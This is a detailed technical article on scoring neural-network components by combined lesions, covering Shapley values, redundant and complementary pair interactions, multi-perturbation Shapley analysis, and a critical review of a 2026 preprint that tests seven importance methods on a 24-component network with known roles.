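Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, give a definition of the pair interaction that is easier to picture. They calculate the Shapley value of the two components treated as a single unit, then subtract the Shapley value each component has when the other is out of action. The result is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 for the R pair and 3 − 0 − 0 = +3 for the S pair. The two definitions always agree for pairs. Kaufman and colleagues interpret a negative result as functional overlap or redundancy.

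Shapley values and interaction scores still can't tell the standby, D, from N. D's Shapley value and its interaction with T are both 0, as are N's, because only a substitution can reveal D's role.

### Groups of three

For the two pairs in the example, the index contains no more information than J, but the two measures can differ in larger groups. If R3 can do the same job as R1 and R2, J is 0 for every pair, but the interaction index also covers contexts in which R3 is off. The interaction is 0 in the half of the orders where R3 comes on before the pair, and −3 in the half where it comes on after. The index is therefore −1.5 for each of the three pairs, which shows the redundancy that J does not.

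Averaging can also hide an interaction that J detects. Suppose a module of three components contributes its 3 points whenever at least two of them are on. The interaction between any two components is +3 when the third is off, because both are then needed, and −3 when the third is on, because either one is then enough. The average is 0, the same as for unrelated components. J for the same pair is +3, because removing one component loses no points and removing both loses all 3.

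| Module of three, worth 3 points | Shapley value of each | J for each pair | Interaction index for each pair | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | +3 |
| Any two are enough | 1 | +3 | 0 | −6 |
| All three are needed | 1 | −3 | +1.5 | +3 |

The three-way interaction extends the subtraction to three components. It is the score with all three, minus the score with each pair, plus the score with each one alone, minus the score with none. It is +3 for two opposite roles, when any one component is enough and when all three are needed, so its sign does not mean what it does for pairs.

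J and the interaction index together distinguish all three modules from one another and from unrelated components, for which both are zero. Either score alone would fail to distinguish one of the modules from unrelated components. Shapley values do not help tell the modules apart, because every component in all three has a value of 1.

### Multi-perturbation analysis

The idea of scoring components from many combined lesions comes from computational neuroscience. *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) presented a forerunner of the Shapley method. Its algorithm assigns each neuron a contribution, adds up the contributions of the neurons left intact by a lesion, and uses a curve to turn this sum into a predicted performance. It adjusts the contributions and the curve in turn until the predictions match the performance measured after the lesions as closely as possible.

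The test network had ten neurons, wired by hand to include redundancy, feedback and a switch. Neuron 8, for instance, responds only when neurons 2 and 3 are both on. Performance was defined as the activity of neuron 10. Lesioning one neuron at a time did not reveal the importance of neurons 4, 5 and 6, which take part in redundant interactions. A score based on the correlation between a neuron's activity and performance was high for neuron 9, which has no influence on performance.

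The new algorithm learned from 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations, some with few neurons lesioned and some with nearly all. It identified every neuron that mattered, and its predictions on 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.9978 with actual performance. These results could be checked against which neurons were known to matter and how they were connected, but there was no known correct score for each neuron.

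One curve and one number per neuron can't exactly fit the eight-component example. S2 alone scores 0 and R2 alone scores 3, so R2 needs a larger number than S2. But R1, S1 and S2 together score 6, while R1, S1 and R2 together score 3, so S2 also needs a larger number than R2, which is impossible. The algorithm can find a good compromise, but it can't represent an "or" and an "and" exactly in the same network.

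*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values and called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, or MSA. According to Kaufman and colleagues, MSA was first applied to a neural model of how the lamprey controls swimming and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) applied the method to networks that control simulated agents. An evolutionary process had produced those networks, so no one had chosen each neuron's role.

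The most detailed study of this kind is Fakhar and Hilgetag's *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022). They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. They lesioned every neuron and every connection, first one at a time and then in combinations drawn from 1,000 random orders.

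In single-lesion tests, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing neuron 0 together with all 11 of its connections did almost no damage. MSA ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron and attributed its importance to the self-connection. It also gave a large negative value to a connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0, which had looked unimportant when lesioned alone.

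Fakhar and Hilgetag then traced the cause to the inputs of neuron 0, which makes the agent do nothing. Neuron −4 excites neuron 0, and the self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, the agent selects neuron 0's action over the others too often and stands still. If neuron 0 also loses its input from neuron −4, it stays quiet and the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second lesion repairs the damage from the first.

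The effect also shows that a positive interaction index does not always indicate a complementary pair. Let L be the self-connection and I the harmful input, and suppose the score is 3 unless I works without L:

score = 3·(1 − I + I·L)

The interaction between L and I is 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 = +3, the same as for S1 and S2. But losing both L and I does no damage, whereas losing both S1 and S2 lowers performance by 3 points. The Shapley values separate the two cases: they are +1.5 for L and −1.5 for I, but +1.5 for both S1 and S2. Shapley values and pair interactions are therefore most useful when reported together.

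Fakhar and Hilgetag call their network a ground-truth model, but evolution set its structure, and they worked out the role of the self-connection only after MSA had pointed to it. The study is good evidence that single lesions can miss an important mechanism, but weaker evidence that the Shapley ranking is correct. MSA ranks neuron 0 first, yet the network plays about equally well without it, so the single lesion is more useful than the ranking for deciding which neuron to delete.

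The single lesions that most changed the correlations between neurons' activities also tended to lower the score most. The changes in correlations showed no such relationship with the Shapley values. The agreement with the score gives only limited support to the single-lesion ranking, because both measurements came from the same single lesions and provide little information about what happens when several parts fail.

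*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends MSA to much larger networks, including the language model Mixtral. Each component gets a separate value for its contribution to every pixel, token or other part of the output, instead of one number overall. These values can show where in the output a component matters, but they don't separate redundancy from complementarity, because each is still a Shapley value. If the "or" term and the "and" term fed two separate outputs, R1 would get 1.5 on one and S1 would get 1.5 on the other. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions do not reveal redundancy.

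Of these studies, only the one on the hand-wired ten-neuron network compared its scores with roles the researchers had fixed beforehand. The later studies used more realistic systems that are harder to check.

### The cost of testing combinations

An exact Shapley value requires the score of every subset of components. There are 256 subsets for eight components and almost 17 million for 24, and each additional component doubles the number. Most applications therefore sample random orders. Each order requires about one run per component and yields one measurement of the rise for every component. For the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, 1,000 orders would take 144,000 runs, each on a whole set of prompts. Dixit and colleagues used 1,000 orders, and their analysis of Mixtral took nearly nine days.

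The number of orders needed depends on how strongly the components interact. C adds 4 points in every order, so a single order gives its exact value. R1 adds 0 or 3 points with equal probability, so its average has a standard error of 0.15 after 100 orders and 0.05 after 1,000. Components that interact strongly with others, which are the ones that single lesions misjudge, therefore need the most samples. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which uses the results so far to decide where further samples would be most useful.

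Pair interactions take more computation to measure. Each pair needs four runs per context, so testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in 100 contexts each would take over 4 million runs. Fakhar and Hilgetag reduced their sample from 1,000 orders to 100 for pair interactions, and looked for paradoxical effects only among interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They point out that this cut-off was arbitrary and directly affected how many such effects they found.

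Some of this information is already in the orders sampled for Shapley values, which show which components were on when R1 came on. If we group R1's rises by whether R2 was already on, they average 3 without R2 and 0 with it. For S1 and S2 the pattern is reversed. In larger groups the difference between the two averages is not exactly the interaction index, but it can still help identify pairs to examine further.

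Another way to save runs is to predict their results. Kaufman and colleagues had data on 21 of the 32 possible combinations of deletions among five yeast genes, and on 31 of the 256 possible combinations of destroyed pairs among eight pairs of neurons in a worm. They trained a statistical model on these data and used it to predict the rest. In cross-validation, it explained 79.6 per cent of the variance for the yeast and 65 to 80 per cent for the worm. They argue that the Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, since errors tend to cancel in the average if the model is unbiased.

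That condition is hard to meet for redundant components. If no experiment in the training data removes both R1 and R2, their term is always worth 3 points, and the data contain no evidence of what happens when both are missing. The model's errors would then all go in the same direction. Tomaszewski's experiment with 24 components tests a learned predictor on pairs it has not seen.

Sampling can be much cheaper if only a few interactions exist. We can write any score as a sum of terms, one for each subset of components. For the eight-component example, the sum is:

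score = 4·C + 3·T + 3·R1 + 3·R2 − 3·R1·R2 + 3·S1·S2

Only six of the 256 possible terms are nonzero. Kaufman and colleagues found that six of 32 terms also described the yeast data fairly accurately. But they selected those terms after measuring or predicting all 32 outcomes, so the short formula made the result easier to read but didn't reduce the number of experiments needed.

An experimenter who knows beforehand that no term has more than two members can determine the whole formula from 37 measurements instead of 256: the intact network, the eight single lesions and the 28 pair lesions. A network with 144 heads would need 10,441. But the assumption fails for the group in which any one of R1, R2 and R3 is enough. The formula would predict no damage from losing all three, when the true damage is 3 points.

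### Exhaustive checks on ten-neuron systems

When a system is small enough, researchers can avoid these assumptions and test every subset. Mahdavi and colleagues did so in ApproxBrain, a preprint, before applying their methods to the fruit fly. They defined seven artificial systems of ten neurons each:

- a system in which the damages simply add up
- a redundant pair
- a pair in which both neurons are necessary
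- a system that works as long as a certain number of neurons survive
- a small necessary core among neurons that do nothing
- several planted blocks of neurons
- two separate groups, either of which is enough

These systems are mathematical functions rather than trained or simulated networks. Each has only 1,024 subsets of neurons, so the smallest set that preserved the function was easy to find. The test was whether a search limited to 200 evaluations would find a set of the same size.

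Greedy backward elimination reached the smallest size in all 21 cases (seven systems with three random seeds each). It removes the neuron whose removal does the least damage, measures the remaining neurons again, and repeats until any further removal would do too much damage. The researchers' own method, which removes random groups of neurons as well as single ones, missed the smallest size in 11 of the 21 cases, although they had expected it to do better than greedy elimination. For the worst systems, it kept 0.42 neurons too many on average.

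The greedy search avoids the mistake that a ranking makes because it measures damage again after each removal. Deleting every component with a single-lesion damage of zero removes both R1 and R2, and the whole term is lost. After the greedy search removes R1, the damage from removing R2 rises from zero to 3 points, so the search keeps R2. Mahdavi and colleagues give this as the reason that ranking neurons fails when interactions are positive in J's sense. They did not run a ranking method on the ten-neuron systems, but the argument follows from the definition of a redundant pair.

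The greedy search finds a sufficient set but doesn't identify the components' roles. It discards R1 along with N, and keeps R2 as necessary along with C. If it had removed R2 first, R1 and R2 would have swapped places.

The greedy search is also not exact for every small system. Suppose a function works if A works or if B and C both work. No single lesion does any damage, so the search may remove A first. It then has to keep both B and C, although A alone would have been enough. The preprint's system with two alternative groups does not test this, because its two solutions are the same size.

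In larger systems, the greedy search also runs out of evaluations. Mahdavi and colleagues hid a three-neuron oscillator in a simulated network of 40 neurons. After 480 evaluations, both searches had kept the whole oscillator, but the greedy search still had 24 neurons left on average, compared with 6.7 for the group-based search. One round of greedy search takes about as many evaluations as there are neurons left, so its success with ten neurons is little evidence that it would work in networks with thousands.

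The preprint identifies a neuron's role by measuring whether losing that neuron alone does damage and whether it takes part in positive interactions. These measurements can separate R1 and R2 from N, but not S1 and S2 from C. Its list of contributions cites a table of roles as evidence for this classification, but the preprint contains no such table.

The text and the results table also disagree about the redundant pair. According to the text, the smallest sufficient set has two neurons for this pair and for the pair in which both neurons are necessary, so only the interaction can distinguish them. The table gives one neuron for the redundant pair, which must be right if either neuron is enough. The size of the smallest set would therefore also distinguish the pairs in these two systems. The sign of the interaction is nevertheless more informative in a larger network, where the size of the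 smallest set gives only a total.

The sign is also more reliable than the magnitude. Mahdavi and colleagues confirmed that their estimator gives exactly zero where it should on artificial functions, but they have not established how much its results vary under the damage measure they use for the fly. An earlier version had a sign error, and they recommend that others reproduce the corrected values before relying on their magnitude.

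Finding the interacting pairs is a separate difficulty. When the researchers drew pairs from a pool of candidates, 42 per cent had a positive interaction, compared with 14 per cent of pairs drawn at random. In the system with planted blocks, neither sampling method found any pairs with a positive interaction.

One of the search methods detects redundancy as a by-product. It first tries to remove a whole group of neurons. If that fails, it splits the group, tests each part separately, and then tries to remove together all the parts that were harmless on their own. If R1 and R2 are a redundant pair and fall in different parts, each part passes its own test, but removing both fails. In runs on twelve-neuron systems, this final step failed in 72.7 per cent of attempts with a redundant pair and in 75 per cent of attempts when a certain number of neurons had to survive. It never failed when the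 damage from separate removals added up, when both neurons of a pair were necessary, or when only a small core of neurons mattered.

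## What happened when seven methods were scored on one network containing every role?

Each of Mahdavi and colleagues' ten-neuron systems contained one kind of structure, so no method had to distinguish redundant from complementary pairs in the same network. In an August 2026 preprint, Tomaszewski, a computer scientist at Opole University of Technology in Poland, put every role into one network and scored seven methods on it.

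The preprint is mainly about Self-Interventional Learning, a proposal in which a network lesions its own components, records the damage, and uses the records to train a model that predicts the damage from lesions nobody has run. Tomaszewski needed components with known roles to check what such a model had learned, and ran ordinary importance methods for comparison. Having the network lesion itself makes little difference to the results, because an outside experimenter could run the same lesions and train the same model.

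### The network and its answer key

The network has 24 components:

- three critical components
- three redundant pairs
- three complementary pairs
- two replaceable components, each with its own standby
- three peripheral components, which contribute very little
- two neutral components, which contribute nothing

The input is a list of 12 random numbers, which a fixed circuit turns into a probability between 0 and 1. Tomaszewski generated yes-or-no labels for the inputs only to confirm that the intact network defined a nontrivial classification problem. Each random seed gives a new copy of the network, with the components renamed U00 to U23 in a new order so that their names don't reveal their roles.

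The damage from a lesion is:

damage = average of (intact output − lesioned output)² ÷ variance of the intact output

The average and the variance are computed over thousands of random inputs. Suppose the intact network outputs 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, which gives a variance of 0.16. A lesion that moves these outputs to 0.7 and 0.3 changes each by 0.2. The squared change is 0.04, so the damage is 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25. A lesion that makes the output 0.5 on every input causes damage of 1.

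Squaring the change could have made the answer key wrong by giving unrelated components a nonzero J. If lesioning one component changes the output by a, lesioning an unrelated one changes it by b, and the changes add up, then lesioning both changes it by a + b. The square of that is a² + b² + 2ab, so J is the average of 2ab divided by the variance. In the eight-component example, every contribution was constant, so squaring gave the unrelated pair C and T a J of +24. With random inputs, a and b are positive on some inputs and negative on others. If they vary independently around zero, the products cancel on average and J stays close to zero.

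An audit beforehand checked the designed roles in each copy on 60,000 random inputs. A copy that failed would have counted as invalid, and the protocol did not allow replacing it without reporting it.

### The lesion budget

The seven methods were a random ranking, weight magnitude, activation magnitude, a gradient score, single-lesion damage, and two statistical models. One model learned only from single lesions. The other, called the pairwise learner, also learned from pair lesions and substitutions. The pairwise learner predicts the damage from an untried lesion using general features of the components and pairs involved.

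Predicting a pair's joint damage from single-lesion damage requires an assumption. Tomaszewski used the simplest one, that the joint damage is the sum of the two single damages. This additive rule is equivalent to setting J to zero for every pair.

For each copy of the network, the pairwise learner had the results of 88 interventions: all 24 single lesions, 56 pair lesions and 8 substitutions. The 56 pthe learner saw are about a fifth of the 276 possible pairs. Lesioning all 276 would have revealed every redundant and complementary pair without any learning, because J defines those roles. The experiment tests whether a model can fill in the other four-fifths. This is useful to know for larger networks, where even a fifth of the pairs is a lot. For the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, it would be about 2,100 lesions.

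A fixed rule allocated 40 per cent of the 56-pair budget to pairs with similar wiring, 25 per cent to pairs with correlated activity, 20 per cent to pairs whose members did a lot of damage on their own, and 15 per cent to random pairs. In each copy, one redundant pair, one complementary pair and one standby relation were always held out, along with a random quarter of the remaining pairs and half of the possible substitutions. Nobody ran these held-out interventions until the model was final, so their results could not influence it.

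After a pilot on five copies, which served only to find technical faults, Tomaszewski ran the experiment on 20 new ones.

### Scores for each role

For critical components, the preprint scores each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. For the other roles, the preprint uses average precision (AP). To calculate AP, we go down the ranking, note at each true case what share of the list so far is true, and average those shares.

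| Role | Score | Pairwise learner | Single-lesion damage or additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | AUROC | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Replaceable, with standby | AP | 0.746 | 0.064 |
| Redundant | AP | 0.541 | 0.011 |
| Complementary | AP | 0.016 | 0.011 |

Weight magnitude and the gradient score also reached 1.000 on the critical components. Tomaszewski treats this result as a sanity check, and it is easy to pass because the critical components have large effects by design. In the eight-component example, single lesions would rank C below S1, S2 and T if its coefficient were 2 instead of 4, even though its role would be the same. The perfect scores therefore show that these methods find components with large effects, but not that they can recognise a contribution no other component shares.

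The pairwise learner did better on replaceability than on any other relation, beating the single-lesion baseline in all 20 copies. Each copy has two standby relations, one of which is always held out. If the learner ranked the other one first simply because it had already tried that substitution, the AP would be (1 + 2/r) ÷ 2, where r is the held-out relation's rank. An AP of 0.75 corresponds to fourth place, so the learner must often have ranked the held-out relation high as well.

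Identifying the standby may not be hard when it is a functional duplicate of the component it replaces, as it is in this network, because similar activity and wiring could reveal it. Similarity is much less informative in trained transformers, where *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* reports a rank correlation of −0.005 between the similarity of two components' parameters and how well other pathways can absorb a component's effect.

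### What chance looks like for rare pairs

The 0.011 in the last two rows of the table isn't really an experimental result. *Predicting breast cancer risk using interacting genetic and demographic factors* writes AP as a sum over the cut-off points of a ranking:

AP = Σ (recall at this cut-off − recall at the previous one) × precision at this cut-off

Precision is the share of selected cases that are true, and recall is the share of true cases that are selected. The additive rule predicts J = 0 for all 276 pairs, so they all tie and the only cut-off selects every pair. Recall therefore goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, and precision is 3 ÷ 276 = 0.01087, whatever the damages are. The preprint gives this value for both redundancy and synergy.

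The match also shows that the ranking covers all 276 pairs, including those the learner had already lesioned. If it covered only the roughly 70 held-out pairs, the tied score would be higher.

AP is still the right kind of score for this problem. Suppose a method ranked the three true pairs 11th, 12th and 13th. It would have a high AUROC of 0.96 even though the first ten pairs on its list were all wrong, while its AP would be 0.16. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn that the curves used to calculate AUROC can make a method look more reliable than it is when false cases vastly outnumber true ones.

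But the tied score is lower than what a random ranking gets on average, because a shuffled list sometimes has a true pair near the top by luck. For n true cases among N, the expected AP of a random order is:

(1/N) · [H + (n − 1)(N − H)/(N − 1)], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

With N = 276 and n = 3, this gives 0.030. Three true pairs spread evenly through the list, at ranks 69, 138 and 207, would still have an AP of 0.0145.

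The pairwise learner's score of 0.016 for complementary pairs is therefore about what a random ranking would get. The random average is 0.030, but with 20 copies the difference could easily be luck. No copy had a true complementary pair among its top three candidates. Tomaszewski had fixed four hypotheses in advance, and only the one about complementary pairs failed (p = 0.19 after correcting for four tests), even though a random ranking would usually beat the baseline used in that test.

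The score of 0.541 for redundant pairs is far above every chance baseline. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the advantage over the additive rule is 0.354 to 0.707.

### How many true pairs had the learner already measured?

The preprint doesn't report this number, although it matters a great deal for the 0.541. But the experiment's rules limit it. Of the three redundant pairs in each copy, one was always excluded from lesioning and each of the other two had a 25 per cent chance of being excluded, so an average of 1.5 pairs were available.

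If the recipe had picked its 56 pairs at random from the roughly 206 available, it would have included 0.4 redundant pairs per copy on average. But it favoured pairs with similar wiring and correlated activity, and two components that do the same job are likely to have both. If it included every available redundant pair, and the ranking put those pairs first because their measured J was high, AP would average slightly more than 0.5 even if the learner's predictions for all other pairs were uninformative. In that worst case, almost all of the 0.541 would come from lesions already run.

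The preprint also reports how often the learner got the sign of J right. It was right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs. The learner could never measure 20 of those pairs directly, so at least 18 of its correct answers were for pairs it had not measured. For complementary pairs, it was right in only 11 of 60 cases (18.3 per cent). A model that called every interaction positive would get all the redundant pairs right and none of the complementary ones, so the learner's results may reflect a general bias towards positive J more than any ability to recognise redundancy.

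The seven methods didn't include two simple controls. One is a list of the measured values of J with no predictions, and the other is a ranking of pairs by wiring overlap or correlated activity, which needs no lesions. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of the 0.541 comes from memory, resemblance or learning.

### Why did the complementary pairs go missing?

Tomaszewski names five possible causes of the synergy failure: the features describing each pair, the model's capacity, the choice of lesions, the definition of damage, and how the complementary pairs are built. Tomaszewski tests none of them in the preprint because its protocol ruled out any retuning for synergy after the results were known.

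The definition of damage is the least likely of the five explanations. The audit confirmed the designed roles in every copy, so lesioning the complementary pairs would have revealed them by their negative J. At most, the definition could have made these pairs harder to predict from other lesions.

The choice of lesions is a more likely explanation. If the learner had lesioned a complementary pair in some copy and ranked it first, the AP for that copy would have been at least 0.33. That alone would have raised the average over the 20 copies above the observed 0.016, so it never happened. Either the recipe hardly ever picked a complementary pair, or the model smoothed away the result when it did. The two members of an "and" gate may well receive different inputs and have uncorrelated activity, in which case the recipe's two largest shares would have missed them.

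The recipe may also have biased the predictions. If the 56 pairs it chose were more damaging than average, a model trained on them would tend to overestimate the joint damage of other pairs, and J would be positive for most of them, including complementary pairs. Both sign counts are consistent with this explanation, but checking it would require looking at the individual predictions.

But too few examples can't be the whole explanation. The 56 pairs in the preprint's third experiment were selected at random. If the held-out share was the same as before, about six copies in ten had no complementary pair among the 56, and about six in ten had no redundant pair. Yet the learner handled decisions about redundancy almost perfectly and decisions about complementary pairs badly. This suggests a problem with the features. A general measure of similarity can pick out two components that do the same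 job, but may not pick out two that do different parts of one job.

Nor do learned predictors always lean towards positive J. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on the effects of switching on two genes at once in human cancer cells. The models mostly predicted interactions in which the joint effect is smaller than the sum, which corresponds to a negative J. They rarely predicted joint effects larger than the sum and were even more rarely right about them. (The paper calls those larger effects "synergistic", the reverse of Tomaszewski's usage.)

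Missing the negative interactions could be a serious weakness in practice. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) lesioned features in a trained model of gene activity. Joint damage averaged 0.74 of the sum of the individual damages for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three from the same biological pathway, and no combination tested did more damage than the sum. The paper calls this redundancy, but J is negative for it. A method that detects only positive interactions would find no interactions in such a network.

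The complementary pairs in the 24-component network should be easier to find by lesioning than the redundant pairs, because lesioning either member alone does damage. Eleven components should stand out in the single lesions: the three critical ones, the six complementary ones and the two replaceable ones. These 11 form 55 pairs, one fewer than the budget allows, and lesioning every pair would reveal the three complementary pairs directly. The redundant pairs are all among the other 13 components, which form 78 pairs. Testing both groups would take 133 pair lesions instead of 276, provided that the single lesions distinguish the 11 components from the other 13.

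General search methods also aim to reduce the number of ablations needed in larger models. An article on AIhub describes ProxySPEX, which assumes that when a large group of components interacts, smaller groups within it are likely to matter too. ProxySPEX matched its predecessor, SPEX, with around a tenth of the ablations.

### Predicting damage by addition

The fourth hypothesis concerned how much damage untried interventions would cause. The pairwise learner's average error was 34.5 per cent lower than that of the model trained only on single lesions, and it did better in 19 of 20 copies. But the additive rule, which involves no learning, was much more accurate than both.

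| Predictor | Average error, all held-out cases | Average error, held-out cases chosen for their interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | 0.0039 | 0.0538 |
| Model trained on single lesions | 0.0410 | 0.0208 |
| Pairwise learner | 0.0268 | 0.0278 |

For any pair, the additive rule's error is the size of J. Its overall error is low because most held-out pairs barely interact, as expected in a network where only six of 276 pairs were designed to interact. On the relations that Tomaszewski held out for their interactions, its error was nearly 14 times as large.

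Low error on the interacting pairs isn't evidence that a model has detected the interaction. In the last column, the pairwise learner has half the additive rule's error, but the model trained only on single lesions has an even smaller error, although it had no data on pairs. The eight-component example suggests how this can happen. The joint damage is 3 for R1 and R2, where the additive rule predicts 0, and 3 for S1 and S2, where it predicts 6. A rule that predicts 3 for every pair would be exactly right about both, but wrong about C and T, whose joint damage is 7, and about D and N, whose joint damage is 0. A model that predicts similar damage for every pair can thus have a small error on the interacting pairs and a large error overall, as the model trained on single lesions does.

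The pairwise learner's errors also help explain why it has trouble finding rare interactions. If an effect of 0.054 is typical of the designed pairs, the learner's average error of 0.027 is about half of that, and seven times the average size of J. Because about 270 pairs hardly interact, a few large errors are enough to make false candidates rank above the true ones.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also found that adding the effects of two single-gene perturbations was a strong baseline for predicting the effect of the pair. They trained seven models on 100 single-gene perturbations and 62 pairs, then tested them on 62 other pairs. Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline. None predicted which pairs interact better than a baseline that predicts no change.

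Adding up separate effects is much less reliable for large groups of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched whole groups of attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Disrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit reduced the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, and disrupting the other 118 reduced it by 1.44. The additive rule predicts a drop of 6.19 for all 144 heads, but the measured drop was 3.68. The 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disrupted.

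### The learning curve

In the second experiment, Tomaszewski tested whether more lesions lead to better predictions by training the pairwise learner from scratch on 4, 8, 14, 28 and 56 pair lesions in 30 new copies of the network. The learner also had all 24 single lesions each time, and each larger set of pairs contained the smaller ones. The predictor was a set of boosted decision trees, which repeatedly split the data by simple thresholds and add up many small corrections.

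The average error on held-out pairs fell from 0.0335 with 4 pair lesions to 0.0148 with 56, and the rank correlation between predicted and true damage rose from 0.629 to 0.883. Error trended down in 28 of the 30 copies, and rank correlation trended up in 29. The predictions may still have been improving at 56 lesions, since half of the copies needed all 56 to reach 90 per cent of their improvement.

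This is solid evidence that the learner improves with data, but much of the improvement may come from better approximating the sum of the two single damages. Almost all held-out pairs are nearly additive, and decision trees can only approximate a sum in steps. On the pairs held out for their interactions, the error also fell, but not significantly after correction (p = 0.077). A model trained to predict J instead of the joint damage would have addition built in and could use all its data to learn the departures from it.

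The experiment also compared selecting pairs at random with ranking them by the same four criteria and weights as the first experiment's recipe. The ranking was no better than random selection and was often worse with few lesions. Tomaszewski suggests that favouring pairs that look informative can distort the training data. If so, the recipe may have made the first experiment's learner less accurate. Its average error was 0.027, compared with about 0.014 to 0.015 in the later experiments, which used random selection and the same number of pair lesions. Those figures come from different copies and held-out sets, so the selection method may explain only part of the gap.

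### Choosing what to switch off

In the third experiment, predictions had consequences. The task was to choose one of six pairs to switch off while doing as little damage as possible, and each of 30 new copies faced nine such choices. Three choices depended on redundancy, three on complementary pairs, and three were ordinary. The score is regret:

regret = (damage of the chosen pair − damage of the best pair) ÷ (damage of the worst pair − damage of the best pair)

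A regret of 0 means the best possible choice and 1 means the worst. Nobody had lesioned any of the candidate pairs before the choices were final.

| Way of choosing | All choices | Redundancy | Complementary pairs | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | 0.286 | 0.329 | 0.522 | 0.006 |
| Pairwise learner | 0.261 | 0.012 | 0.561 | 0.211 |

Random choices had an average regret of 0.383. The pairwise learner did significantly better, but its lead over the additive rule could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The additive rule found the best pair in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for the pairwise learner.

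The redundancy column is the preprint's best evidence that the learner can extrapolate. Each member of an unlesioned redundant pair does little damage when switched off alone, so the additive rule makes the pair look ideal to switch off together. The learner almost always avoided such pairs. All the candidates were new to it, so memory can't explain this result, though it might explain the AP of 0.541. Resemblance between the two members could still explain why the learner avoided them.

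On complementary pairs, both methods had higher regret than the average for random choice over all nine choices. Once one member of such a pair is switched off, switching off the other does no further damage, but neither method accounted for this.

The overall average depends on the mix of choices. With equal numbers of each kind, the learner and the additive rule roughly tie. If the set matched the network's actual share of interacting pairs, most choices would be ordinary and the additive rule would do much better. Using the learner for redundancy and addition for everything else would lower the average regret to 0.18, but this requires knowing the kind of choice in advance. Tomaszewski proposes switching between the two methods according to the interactions and uncertainty involved, and leaves how to do so for future work.

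In a control, the learner received the same 56 pair results assigned to the wrong pairs, and its average error rose from 0.014 to 0.074. Its accuracy therefore depends on each lesion being matched to the damage it caused.

### Trained networks, code and replication

The preprint's statistical practice is unusually good. Tomaszewski fixed the hypotheses and held-out sets in advance, used new copies for every main experiment, and reported the failures prominently. But all three experiments use the same template, so their confidence intervals cover only variation between copies of one design. A network with a different kind of "and" gate, or with critical components no stronger than the rest, could produce different scores.

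Earlier experiments in the same preprint used trained image classifiers, whose components' true roles are unknown, and compared ways of choosing the repair that would best protect a network against later damage. In 35 runs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, choosing repairs with a learned model gave an accuracy after damage 0.55 percentage points higher than choosing from directly tested repairs. In 82 runs on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, the advantage was 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model's predictions of a repair's value on CIFAR-10 still had a rank correlation of about 0.69 with its actual value, so the model had learned something real, but using it brought no benefit over direct testing.

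According to the preprint, an appendix to the submission contains the code and fixed protocols, but there is no link to it. No public code, reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Someone with the original files could settle the most important open question without a new experiment, by counting how many of the designed pairs were among the 56 lesions in each copy and scoring the rest separately.

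## How can a test show that another component could take over?

The standbys in Tomaszewski's 24-component network do nothing until the experimenter puts them in place of a working component. Researchers who lesion trained networks, by contrast, have mostly reported components that take over for a lost one without help. Revealing these two kinds of spare component requires different tests.

T and D from the eight-component example can show why. Their term is worth 3 of the network's 13 points, and D could be a replacement for T in three ways:

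- Both active: T and D send the same signal all the time, and the rest of the network needs it only once. This makes them a redundant pair, like R1 and R2.
- Automatic standby: D is silent while T works and starts sending the signal when T stops.
- Manual standby: D stays silent when T stops, and can do T's job only if the experimenter puts it in T's place. This is D's role in the original example.

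| Intervention | Both active | Automatic standby | Manual standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion T | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Lesion T and D | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lesion T, hold D's output at its intact value | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Lesion T, put D in its place | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Lesions alone can't distinguish the first two cases, because both give the same scores in the first two rows and a J of +3. Holding D's output at its intact value does distinguish them. If D was active all along, its intact output is already the full signal, so holding it there changes nothing. If D was an automatic standby, its intact output is zero, so holding it there prevents the takeover and the score falls to 10.

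Only the last row reveals a manual standby. With N in T's place instead of D, the score would stay at 10.

### Conditional co-ablation

Searching for backups by lesioning every pair of components is expensive. If the experimenter already knows which components do the work, a cheaper search is to lesion all of those and then test the remaining components one at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, call the known components the primary set. For every other component u, they compare two effects:

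effect of u in the intact network = output(intact) − output(u lesioned)

effect of u without the primary set = output(primary set lesioned) − output(primary set and u lesioned)

score(u) = size of the second effect − size of the first

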